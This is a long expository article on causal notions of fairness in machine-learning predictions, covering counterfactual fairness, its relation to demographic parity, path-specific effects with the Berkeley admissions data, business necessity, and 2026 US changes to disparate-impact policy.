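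The fair predictor gives different predictions to some people with the same observed features. If two drivers both have a redness of 1.5, the one in group 1 gets a prediction of 0.5 and the one in group 0 gets 1.5, because the same car is evidence of more aggression in group 0. Kusner and colleagues stress that their criterion compares an individual with herself, not with other people who share the same X.

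Adding A to the model does not always help. In another of their examples, a city uses arrest records to predict crime. Segregated housing means that race affects where people live, and people who live in heavily policed neighborhoods are arrested more often for the same behavior. Suppose X = A + U as before but Y = U + 0.5X, so that the neighborhood (X) itself affects arrests (Y). Regression on X and A gives 1.5X − A, which again fits perfectly. But moving someone from group 0 to group 1 raises X by 1 and the prediction by 0.5. A fair predictor must use U alone, and the best one is 1.5U + 0.25.

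### Variables that group membership does not affect

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A, which is the simplest way to satisfy the criterion. This follows from the three steps because changing A alters only its descendants, so every other variable keeps the same distribution, and so does any function of those variables.

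The lemma gives a sufficient condition, and some fair predictors, as written, don't meet it. The insurer's formula X − A uses X, a descendant of A, but subtracting A cancels A's effect on X. This cancellation depends on the exact equations, so Kusner and colleagues build their predictors from U and observed variables that A does not affect.

The lemma also permits variables upstream of A. A mother's race affects her child's race and is not a descendant of it, so a predictor could use the mother's race and still meet the criterion. Kusner and colleagues respond that the mother's race should then be a protected attribute too. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, adds that the modeler has to make this judgment, because the criterion takes the list of protected attributes as given.

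A perfect predictor can fail the criterion. Suppose some borrowers default because prejudiced employers refused to hire them. A bank that predicted exactly who would default would satisfy equalized odds. But some of those borrowers would have repaid had they belonged to another group, so the bank's predictions would not be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they think a predictor should estimate the part of the outcome that group membership did not cause.

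### The FairLearning algorithm and its assumptions

In the red car example, X and A reveal U exactly. Usually the data give only a range of plausible values. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, handles this by sampling:

1. For each person in the training data, use the causal model to draw *m* plausible values of U, given the person's covariates and group.
2. Replace the person with *m* copies, one for each value of U.
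3. Train a predictor of Y on the enlarged dataset, using only U and any covariates that are not descendants of A.
4. For a new person, work out the plausible values of U and report the average prediction over them.

Someone has to supply the causal model. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, from weakest to strongest.

- **Level 1** uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The modeler needs to know which variables come after A but needs no equations. In many problems few or no such variables exist, because race and sex affect so much of what institutions record.
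- **Level 2** postulates hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed ones with some randomness. The modeler chooses them from knowledge of the subject.
- **Level 3** postulates exact equations, for example that a test score equals an amount fixed by race and sex plus an error term. The modeler can then calculate each person's error term and use it as a covariate. This extracts the most information from the data.

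Averaging over U in the last step of FairLearning can make scores unfair when the data measure U less accurately in one group. Suppose a covariate X equals U in group 0, but in group 1 it also contains random error with a variance of 1. If U is standard normal in both groups, the best estimate of U is X in group 0 and X/2 in group 1, the same shrinkage toward the average that economists found in hiring. A group 0 applicant with U = 1 gets a score of 1, but as a member of group 1 she would have scored 0.5 on average. The estimated score is therefore not counterfactually fair, although a rule that used U directly would be. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's supplement that the distribution of predictions can depend on A when the data do not determine U.

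### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from the LSAT (the law school entrance exam), the grade-point average before law school, race and sex. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest.

They believed that race and sex affected LSAT scores, earlier grades and first-year grades, so a Level 1 model had no variables to use. For Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge, K, affected all three and was independent of race and sex, and they predicted first-year grades from the estimated K. For Level 3, they predicted LSAT scores and earlier grades from race and sex, then used the residuals to predict first-year grades.

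| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All variables, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Level 3, leftover terms | 0.918 |
| Level 2, estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors were about 5% and 6% larger than those of the unrestricted model. These errors are for all students together, so they do not show whether the predictions were less accurate for one race than for another.

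To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data, generated students from it, and then generated the same students with a different race or sex. For each pair of groups, they plotted the distribution of predicted grades before and after the change. The two distributions should coincide if the predictor is fair. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model that used all the variables, and caused a similar but smaller shift in the model without race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had almost no effect on the LSAT and only a weak effect on earlier grades in the fitted Level 2 model.

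Leaving out the protected attributes therefore reduced unfairness in the law school example but created it in the red car example, because the two causal graphs differ. In the law school model, race affects the outcome itself, so a predictor given a student's race uses it to raise or lower the predicted grade.

This test could show that, if the model was right, the ordinary predictors were unfair, but not that the new predictors were fair to actual students. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this criticism and replied that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold. They considered checking the assumptions a separate task and conceded that experiments cannot fully do it.

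### Is it just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. It is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness because it needs no causal model. It is often criticized, however, because a college, for example, could satisfy it by admitting the best applicants from one group and random applicants from another.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are nearly the same. They first claimed that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. In the models they considered, background factors are independent of group membership. For a person with given background factors, a counterfactually fair prediction would have the same distribution if the person's group changed. Averaging over the people in each group therefore gives the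 same distribution of predictions for every group.

Their second claim is the converse, that any predictor satisfying parity can be used to construct a counterfactually fair one. They define each person's background factor U as the original predictor's prediction. Because that predictor satisfies parity, U is independent of group membership A. A new predictor that outputs U does not change when A does, so it is counterfactually fair.

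Rosenblatt and Witter also ran six methods on the law school data. Two simply adjust an ordinary model's predictions. One rescales each group's predictions to the mean and standard deviation of the whole population. The other uses ranks, so a student at the 70th percentile of her group gets the prediction at the 70th percentile overall. Rosenblatt and Witter tested whether the predictions have the same typical value in four groups formed by race and sex. A small *p*-value is evidence against parity.

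| Method | Root mean squared error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Without race and sex | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaling by mean and standard deviation | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Rescaling by rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The two adjustments satisfied parity as well as Level 2 did, with less error and far less computation. Level 3 was more accurate than either adjustment but clearly failed the parity test.

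The red car example shows why the claim is appealing. If the insurer enforces parity by rescaling its unfair predictions, 0.8(X − 0.5), within each group, the result is about 0.89U. This predictor is counterfactually fair, even though the rescaling used no causal information.

Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replied that this happens only because of the equation X = A + U. The equation implies that a driver's redness in one group determines exactly what it would have been in the other. Suppose instead that each driver has two background factors, U₀ for the taste in cars they would have in group 0 and U₁ for the taste they would have in group 1. Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.5. Redness is U₀ in group 0 and 1 + U₁ in group 1.

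The insurer's data look the same as before, and X − A still has the same distribution in both groups. A group 0 driver with a redness of 2 has a score of 2. Had she belonged to group 1, her U₁ would probably have been nearer the average, and her score would have followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.75. The predictor therefore satisfies parity but is not counterfactually fair. Nobody ever observes the same driver in both groups, so nobody can learn the correlation from data.

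A predictor can also be counterfactually fair without satisfying parity. Suppose one group is older than the other because a town's immigration history affected both its ethnic mix and the ages of its residents. Group membership does not cause age, so by the lemma a predictor may use age, and its predictions will then differ between the groups. Versions of the criterion that allow group membership to affect predictions through some causal paths have no simple link to parity either.

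Silva objects that the second claim treats a mathematical construction as a cause. Calling a prediction U does not make it a background factor that influenced anybody's exam results. Rosenblatt and Witter did say that they assumed only a predictor was given, which let them choose the causal model, and that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed. Their theorem is correct in a limited sense, since for any predictor that satisfies parity, someone can invent a causal model in which it is fair. But an adversary could also invent a model that fits the same data and in which the predictor is unfair. Silva's argument is stronger, because a causal model is meant to describe how the data actually came about.

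Parity is still a useful check in the simple models that many applied papers use. If the background factors are independent of group membership and the data determine them exactly, a fair predictor must satisfy parity. The Level 3 model for law students makes both assumptions, but the distribution of its leftover LSAT term differed clearly across the four groups. Silva would say that the causal model is wrong and the definition still holds, but a law school that used the model would not have had fair predictions.

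Researchers still disagree about how counterfactual fairness relates to parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the claim that they are equivalent. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves only that counterfactual fairness implies parity, in a model of Berkeley's admissions without unobserved common causes. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that, in its own causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to parity among people with the same value of a component V. The method computes V from a person's covariates and group, and holds it fixed when the group changes.

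Rosenblatt and Witter also objected to how the original paper's predictors rank people. In a random sample of 40 Black men from the law school data, those predictors produced very different orders, while the two simple adjustments kept the order of the ordinary model. They argued that a fair algorithm should preserve the order within each group because people will find it easier to trust. Silva replied that we should expect predictors that use different information about a noisy outcome to rank people differently. He applied the rank adjustment both to students' true first-year grades and to a regression's predictions of those grades. The two orders agreed only weakly, so preserving the order of an inaccurate predictor is of doubtful value.

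### What the constraint costs

A fairness constraint may also lead to worse decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* by simulating 100,000 college applicants. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. It has a fixed number of places, and it values having students graduate and perhaps also diversity.

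They proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any admissions policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated". Everyone who values graduation and is neutral or positive about diversity would prefer some other policy with no more places. In the simulation, an alternative policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class than each of the causally fair policies.

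Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test score. Suppose the highest chance of admission is 80%, and the applicants who have it are in group 0. Their chance must equal the average chance they would have had as members of group 1. If they could have had any test score in group 1, that average covers all group 1 applicants, none of whom has a chance above 80%. The average can therefore be 80% only if every group 1 applicant has an 80% chance. Everyone else in group 0 must then have an 80% chance too, because their chances must also equal the average they would have had in group 1. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

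The result depends on uncertainty about what a person's score would have been. If belonging to group 1 lowered everyone's score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy the criterion by using a cutoff 50 points lower for group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare because race affects test scores in complicated ways. In the red car example, the equation X = A + U makes the effect uniform. In Silva's variant, where taste in cars is only partly the same across groups, the only strictly fair prediction from redness and group is a constant.

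Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the cost in the favorable case, where covariates and group together determine U and U is independent of A. They proved that the best fair predictor averages two ordinary predictions, one for the person as she is and one for the person she would have been in the other group, weighted by the sizes of the groups. For mean squared error, the cost in accuracy is

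$$p_0\,p_1\;\mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid U,A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid U,A=0]\big)^2\Big],$$

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the groups' shares of the population. In the red car example the cost is zero, because group membership has no effect on accidents. In the arrest example group membership raises the outcome by 0.5 at every value of U, so the cost is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. Estimating the counterfactuals badly adds to the cost, though Zhou and colleagues show that small errors do limited damage if the predictor is smooth.

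How much accuracy is lost by requiring counterfactual fairness depends on how much group membership affects the outcome and how well the data reveal what a person would have been like in another group. When the data reveal little about this, a strict reading of the criterion allows little except a lottery. Rosenblatt and Witter use a relaxed version in their tests, which requires only that a person's actual and counterfactual predictions be close with high probability. This gives a modeler more room, but a small allowance is not enough for a college that is very uncertain about its applicants' counterfactual scores.

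Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measured how much accuracy is lost by enforcing causal fairness on census, credit and criminal justice data, and concluded that the two are almost always in tension. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) argues that accuracy on recorded data is the wrong goal if the records reflect past bias. Under certain assumptions, the trade-off disappears when the goal is accuracy in an unbiased population. For example, if a city wants to predict who commits crimes, a model is no worse for failing to reproduce unequal arrests.

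Part of Silva's note addresses the objections of Nilforoshan and colleagues, though he does not mention them. He distinguishes predictions from decisions, and admits that the original paper sometimes confused the two. In his view, counterfactual fairness only restricts what information a prediction may use. A college can predict first-year grades fairly and then apply a separate rule, such as a minimum intake from disadvantaged backgrounds, so the criterion is not meant to settle by itself how places are allocated. This answers the complaint about diversity better than the one about graduates, because a separate rule cannot restore information about academic ability that the fair prediction has left out.

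Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and have the college choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity at whatever weight the college gives it. They accept that this also requires causal estimates, since the college has to know what would happen to the students it admits, and that people may disagree about the weights.

Silva also considers a harder objection, that a fair prediction may be too optimistic when a disadvantage persists. Suppose that two law school applicants each have a grade average of 3.0, and that one has a disability that lowers grades by 0.4. Without the disability she would have had 3.4, and with it the other applicant would have had 2.6. A predictor that averages each person's two grades gives them 3.2 and 2.8, so the disabled applicant gets credit for earning the same grades despite her disability. But she will still have the disability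 in law school, and may do less well there than the fair prediction implies. Likewise, a business owner who faces prejudiced customers really is more likely to default on a loan.

Silva acknowledges these risks and suggests using ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases before ranking the rest by fair ones. He also suggests that governments or charities could cover part of the losses on loans to such owners, and that universities could make it easy for struggling students to transfer to a program that suits them better.

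## Which causal pathways make a difference unfair

Counterfactual fairness forbids any overall effect of group membership on a prediction, whichever causal route the effect takes. This can be too strict, because people often consider some of these routes acceptable. The best-known example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, where sex affected which department people applied to, and some departments were much harder to get into than others.

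### Admissions at Berkeley

In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues published an analysis of Berkeley's 1973 admissions. Textbooks usually reprint the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Women who applied | Men who applied | Share of women admitted | Share of men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
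| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30.4% | 44.5% |

Overall, the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. Yet four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate, and in the other two the men's rate was at most 4 points higher. The overall gap arose because half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

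Whether this was unfair to women depends on how we view the choice of department. If applicants simply chose the subjects they wanted to study, it is hard to blame the admissions committees for the 14-point gap. But if teachers had steered girls away from the subjects with more places, the university passed on somebody else's unfairness, and if the university had funded fewer places in the subjects that women preferred, it added its own. The admission figures would be the same in all three cases.

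*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simplified admissions example to show how little can be learned from the overall gap in admission rates. In one model, 50% of women and 70% of men apply to the sciences, which admit 80% of applicants, and the rest apply to the arts and humanities, which admit 10%. The university ignores gender and admits 45% of women and 59% of men. In the other model, which a team of "evil" data scientists presents in court for the plaintiffs, the university ignores department and admits 10% of women and 24% of men, so the gap is again 14 points. Admission rates by department would show that the second model is false, but not whether the women in the first had freely chosen where to apply.

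### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, propose that modelers label variables to record which causal pathways they consider unfair. Their definitions refer to directed paths, which are chains of arrows that all point the same way. A variable blocks a path if it lies on the path between the two ends.

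- A **resolving variable** is one that the protected attribute A influences in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory.
- A variable exhibits **unresolved discrimination** if it is not itself resolving and some directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.
- A **proxy** is a descendant of A that we think should not affect the prediction. Typically it is something observable that correlates strongly with A, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home.
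- A variable exhibits **potential proxy discrimination** if it is not itself a proxy and some directed path from A reaches it through a proxy.

In the Berkeley admissions example, the path gender → department → admission is acceptable if department is a resolving variable. A direct arrow from gender to admission cannot be made acceptable in this way, because there is no variable between the two that could be resolving.

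Kilbertus and colleagues call the approach based on resolving variables the skeptic viewpoint, because every path from A counts as a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The two viewpoints differ over unlabeled variables, so even a modeler who labels nothing is choosing which paths to allow. Under the skeptic viewpoint, if there are no resolving variables, A may not affect the prediction by any path. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the result is a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

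Because a proxy may affect other covariates, the paper also defines proxy discrimination in terms of an intervention. A predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on P if, for all values *p* and *p′*,

$$P\big(R \mid do(P=p)\big) = P\big(R \mid do(P=p')\big).$$

In words, if someone could set everybody's proxy to *p*, and then to *p′* instead, the predictions would have the same distribution both times.

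Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a written test. Speaking another language at home lowers an applicant's test score by 10 points, and the employer has decided that home language should not count. If the model leaves out home language, the test score still carries the 10-point reduction. A model that includes home language can add the 10 points back. In the paper's linear version, a proxy P (here, home language) changes a covariate X (the test score) by β per unit, and the prediction is λ_X X + λ_P P. The proxy has no overall influence on the prediction if λ_P = −βλ_X. Leaving the proxy out is enough only if it affects none of the model's other inputs.

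Kilbertus and colleagues also build on Hardt and colleagues' proof that "oblivious" tests cannot distinguish certain situations. No such test can determine, in general, whether the best predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even after the modeler has labeled the resolving variables.

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define a proxy more narrowly, as a variable that predicts an outcome only because the protected characteristic is causally linked to that outcome, possibly through a variable that is unavailable or unmeasurable. For example, if a hospital leaves out group membership, postcode may still predict death because it reveals the group, and the group reveals something about a missing variable U. If U is the only link between group and death, postcode would stop being useful once the hospital recorded U.

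### Effects along chosen paths

A label on a variable applies to every path through it, which is sometimes too crude. Suppose that gender affects department choice partly through an applicant's own interests and partly through guidance from teachers. One might accept

gender → department → admission

but object to

gender → guidance → department → admission.

Calling department a resolving variable would excuse both. A path-specific effect separates them by changing A along the chosen path only and holding it at its original value everywhere else. Write 0 for women and 1 for men, G for guidance and D for department. The effect along the second path is

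$$P\big(Y_{0,\,D(0,\,G(1))}=1\big)-P\big(Y_{0,\,D(0,\,G(0))}=1\big).$$

This is how much the admission rate would change if every applicant were a woman but received the guidance she would have received as a man, and chose her department in light of that guidance.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) use path-specific effects as a fairness constraint. The modeler decides which paths are discriminatory, and A must have no effect on the prediction along any of them. Kilbertus and colleagues object that judging every path is tedious. With ten mediators that each affect all the later ones, there are 1,024 paths from A to the outcome.

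### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) sort the paths into three classes. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) applies their definitions to predictions. Let Ŷ = 1 be a positive prediction and W the mediators. Ŷ₁ is the prediction a person would get as a member of group 1, and Ŷ₁,W₀ is the prediction the person would get as a member of group 1 if the mediators had the values they take in group 0.

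The **direct effect** is

$$DE = P(\hat Y_{1,W_0}=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y_0=1\mid A=0).$$

For members of group 0, the direct effect is how much their rate of positive predictions would change if the model treated them as members of group 1 while their mediators stayed the same.

The **indirect effect** is

$$IE = P(\hat Y_{1,W_0}=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y_1=1\mid A=0).$$

Suppose the model already treats the same people as members of group 1. This is how much their rate would change if their mediators went from the values they would have in group 1 back to their current values.

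The **spurious effect** is

$$SE = P(\hat Y_1=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y_1=1\mid A=1).$$

The spurious effect is how much the rate would differ between people actually in group 0 and people actually in group 1 if everyone's group were set to 1. It comes from causes that group membership shares with other variables. "Spurious" means only that group membership does not cause the difference, which may be as large and as harmful as any other.

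The three effects add up to the observed gap:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=DE-IE-SE.$$

The minus signs appear because the indirect and spurious effects measure a change from group 1 to group 0, the reverse of the direct effect.

The same equation holds for average scores. Suppose a hospital's patients are all over 60, and its risk score adds 2 points for belonging to group 1, 3 points for each hour of delay before admission and 4 points for each decade of age above 60. Group 1 patients live farther away, which delays them by an extra hour. They are also five years older on average because of the town's immigration history and not group membership. The direct effect is 2, the indirect effect −3 and the spurious effect −2, so the gap is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points.

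At Berkeley, the admission decision takes the place of the prediction. This analysis assumes that gender shares no causes with the other variables and that no unmeasured variable affects both department choice and admission. If women had applied to the same departments but each department had admitted them at the rate it admitted men, their overall admission rate would still have been about 30%. The direct effect of gender on admission is therefore practically zero, and the indirect effect through department choice accounts for the whole gap.

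The answer changes if men are the starting point. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the equation in both directions. If each department had admitted men at the rate it admitted women, about 52% of the men would have got in instead of 45%, so by this calculation the departments favored women by 7 points and the choice of department lowered women's admission rate by 21. Department A accounts for most of the difference between the two directions, since its 20-point advantage for women counts for 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. Neither direction shows direct discrimination against women, but reporting only one means choosing how large the effect of department choice appears.

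Direct and indirect effects can also cancel. In an example from the 2022 paper, women at a company perform one unit better than men on average, and an executive pays men one unit more for the same performance. Every employee earns what they would have earned as the other sex, so the salaries are counterfactually fair, yet the executive discriminates directly against women. Removing the overall gap doesn't guarantee that the effects behind it disappear. Plečko and Bareinboim tried three published methods for equalizing the groups' rates of high-risk predictions on the COMPAS data. All three shrank the gap substantially, but none eliminated the direct, indirect and spurious effects.

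### The business necessity set

Under the doctrine of business necessity, US law lets an employer use some criteria that disadvantage a group if the criteria matter enough to the business. Plečko and Bareinboim represent this doctrine as a set of causal pathways that the decision-maker may use. The effect of A on the prediction through any pathway outside the set must be zero, as Nabi, Shpitser and Chiappa require.

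Those earlier papers put no limit on the effect along a pathway inside the set. In the 2023 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim add the requirement that the effect on the prediction should equal the effect on the real outcome along the same pathway. In the hospital example, suppose the set contains the path through delay. If the extra hour really raises the death rate in group 1 by 3 points, the score may reflect those 3 points. If the score added 5 points, business necessity would not excuse the other 2.

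If the set of allowed pathways is empty, all three effects must be zero, so the predictions satisfy demographic parity. If the set contains every pathway, the criterion becomes predictive parity, applied here to each score instead of to everyone flagged. The best predictor meets it if it uses group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore call the choice between the two criteria a "false dichotomy", since a designer can also allow only some pathways. This is a useful way to see the conflict, but people who disagreed about the criteria will now disagree about which pathways to allow.

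A threshold can also widen a gap between groups. If the average scores in two groups are 49 and 51 and hardly vary within each group, a cutoff of 50 turns a 2-point gap in scores into a gap of nearly 100 percentage points in decisions. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong business necessity and considers the effect of the score separately from the effect added by converting it into a decision.

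### How the law sorts them

US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact comes from practices that appear neutral and does not require intent. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct effect and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious effects, except those that business necessity justifies.

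*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the usual steps of an employment case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. That last step could be relevant to missing variables, since a plaintiff might argue that a better test was available.

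The closest concepts in European Union law are direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

During 2026 the US government turned against disparate impact. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. In its view, employers should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Several agencies gave up the doctrine in their own fields:

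- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
- The Federal Trade Commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
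- The health department issued a final rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

The employment commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. None of this repeals Title VII, and workers can still sue under it because Congress added the disparate impact test to the law in 1991. People who complain about hospitals or schools that receive federal money are in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot enforce the disparate impact rules for those institutions. Those rules depended on the agencies to enforce them.

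The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would put almost every indirect causal pathway into the business necessity set. The graph of a hiring process would stay the same, but far fewer of its pathways would count as discrimination.

A pending Supreme Court case shows another way in which the law and the graph can differ. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, claim that the school district designed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to disadvantage Asian American students. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that the justices will consider whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must prove disproportionate harm. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says that the ruling could also affect how disparate impact works in employment. The parents allege that the district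 chose the policy in order to discriminate, but a graph of how the policy treats each applicant would omit the district's reasons and contain no direct arrow from race to admission.

### Who should decide

A causal graph makes a vague accusation of discrimination more precise. In the Berkeley admissions case, it separates the claim that committees favored men over women in the same department from the claim that women ended up in the wrong departments for bad reasons. The admission figures count against the claim of favoritism within departments, but testing the other claim requires evidence about schools, advice and funding.

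A causal graph can't settle whether a pathway is unfair, however much data the analyst has. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company hires accountants based on a test. Women do better on it than men of the same age, but older applicants also do better, and the female applicants are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The indirect and spurious effects cancel exactly, at 14 points each. Plečko and Bareinboim say that this might be acceptable if the women left willingly and unfair if bad conditions drove them out, but the graph is the same in both cases.

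Even listing the pathways requires some judgment. A modeler who draws one arrow from gender to department cannot separate a free choice from one shaped by teachers' discouragement. To do that, somebody has to think of including teachers' guidance as a variable and then measure it.

The best argument for having the modeler also sort the pathways into fair and unfair is that somebody must, and the modeler knows what the variables mean and how the institution recorded them. A legislature can't rule on each of a thousand paths. Modelers already make such judgments whenever they drop a column from the data, usually without telling anyone. If they labeled the resolving variables instead, critics could see the judgment and dispute it.

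The argument against letting the modeler decide which pathways are fair is that the modeler usually works for the institution whose conduct is in question. Labeling a single variable, department choice, as resolving makes the entire Berkeley admissions gap acceptable, and an employer's analyst can always find a similar variable. Knowing how to estimate an effect also doesn't qualify anyone to say whether women in 1973 chose their subjects freely. A court hears from the people who were disadvantaged, but a modeler may never meet them. Plečko and Bareinboim themselves expect social consensus and legal requirements to determine the business necessity set.

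The second argument is stronger wherever the labels decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in a program. The modeler can still estimate the size of each pathway and report the result under each plausible set of labels. For Berkeley, the report would show a gap of 14 points if the university should be held responsible for the choice of department, and no gap against women if it should not. The university's leaders would then have to say publicly which figure they accept, and why.

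## From unfair predictions to unfair differences in accuracy

Once someone has decided which causal pathways are fair, a modeler can check whether a model's predictions are consistent with that decision. That check doesn't determine when unequal *accuracy* is unfair, because counterfactual fairness compares two predictions for the same person, whereas an error is the distance between a prediction and an outcome.

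### Fair predictions with unequal errors, and the reverse

The insurer that uses only the redness of the car makes unfair predictions, but its mean squared error is the same in both groups, so an auditor who compared only these errors would not detect the unfairness.

A fair prediction can also be much less accurate for one group than for the other. Suppose redness is still X = A + U, but the accident score is Y = U + AV, where V is a standard normal variable that is unrelated to A and U and that the insurer doesn't record. V might describe the roads each driver uses, if bad roads cause accidents only where group 1 lives. The insurer can still recover U as X − A but has no information about V, so U is the best available prediction. This prediction is counterfactually fair, because changing a driver's group doesn't change U, but its mean squared error is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1.

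By Zhou and colleagues' formula, fairness does not reduce accuracy when group membership makes no difference to the average outcome at each value of U. The insurer's most accurate predictor is therefore fair here, but it still has the error gap.

A counterfactually fair predictor's errors must have the same distribution in both groups if the prediction and the outcome depend only on background factors that are distributed the same way in both groups. So if the prediction depends only on such factors and there is still an error gap, group membership must affect the outcome in some way. The effect doesn't have to change the average outcome. In the example, the only effect of belonging to group 1 is that accidents depend on V.

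Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a stricter criterion that does involve the outcome, called individual equalized counterfactual odds. It compares a person's prediction with the one she would have received in the other group, given the same outcome in both cases. The insurer also passes this test. A driver's group and car determine U, so the prediction is U in either group, whatever the accident score. Detecting the gap in accuracy requires comparing errors between groups.

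### When group membership affects the missing variable

The natural remedy is to record V. Group membership doesn't affect V, so a counterfactually fair predictor may use V. If the groups are equally large, the best prediction from U and V is U + 0.5V, and the mean squared error is 0.25 in both groups. This closes the gap but raises group 0's error from 0 to 0.25. Adding group membership would give the prediction U + AV, which has no error in either group. That prediction isn't counterfactually fair, because a group 0 driver with V = 2 would have received a prediction 2 points higher if they had been in group 1.

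The conflict is harder to avoid when group membership affects the missing variable. In the earlier example about length of stay, suppose the missing variable is D, the number of days that a delay before admission adds to a patient's stay. A negative D means that the patient arrived sooner than usual and had a shorter stay. The stay is Y = X + D, where X is a recorded covariate that group membership doesn't affect. Suppose also that group 1 patients live farther away and their travel times vary more, so that D equals V in group 0 and 2V in group 1, where V is standard normal. Group 1 makes up a fifth of the patients.

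| Prediction | Counterfactually fair? | Mean squared error, group 0 | Mean squared error, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| X + D | No | 0 | 0 |
| X + 1.2V | Yes | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the hospital records the delay and adds the extra days to its prediction, the gap in accuracy closes completely. But a group 1 patient whose delay adds 4 days would have had only 2 days added if she had been in group 0, so her prediction depends on her group.

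The last row shows the best fair way to use the delay. The hospital works out V, which is D for group 0 and D/2 for group 1. It then averages the two groups' predictions, X + V and X + 2V, weighting them by group size. This removes most of the gap, leaving 0.6, but raises group 0's error above zero. It also requires the hospital to know that the same patient's delay would have been exactly twice as long in group 1.

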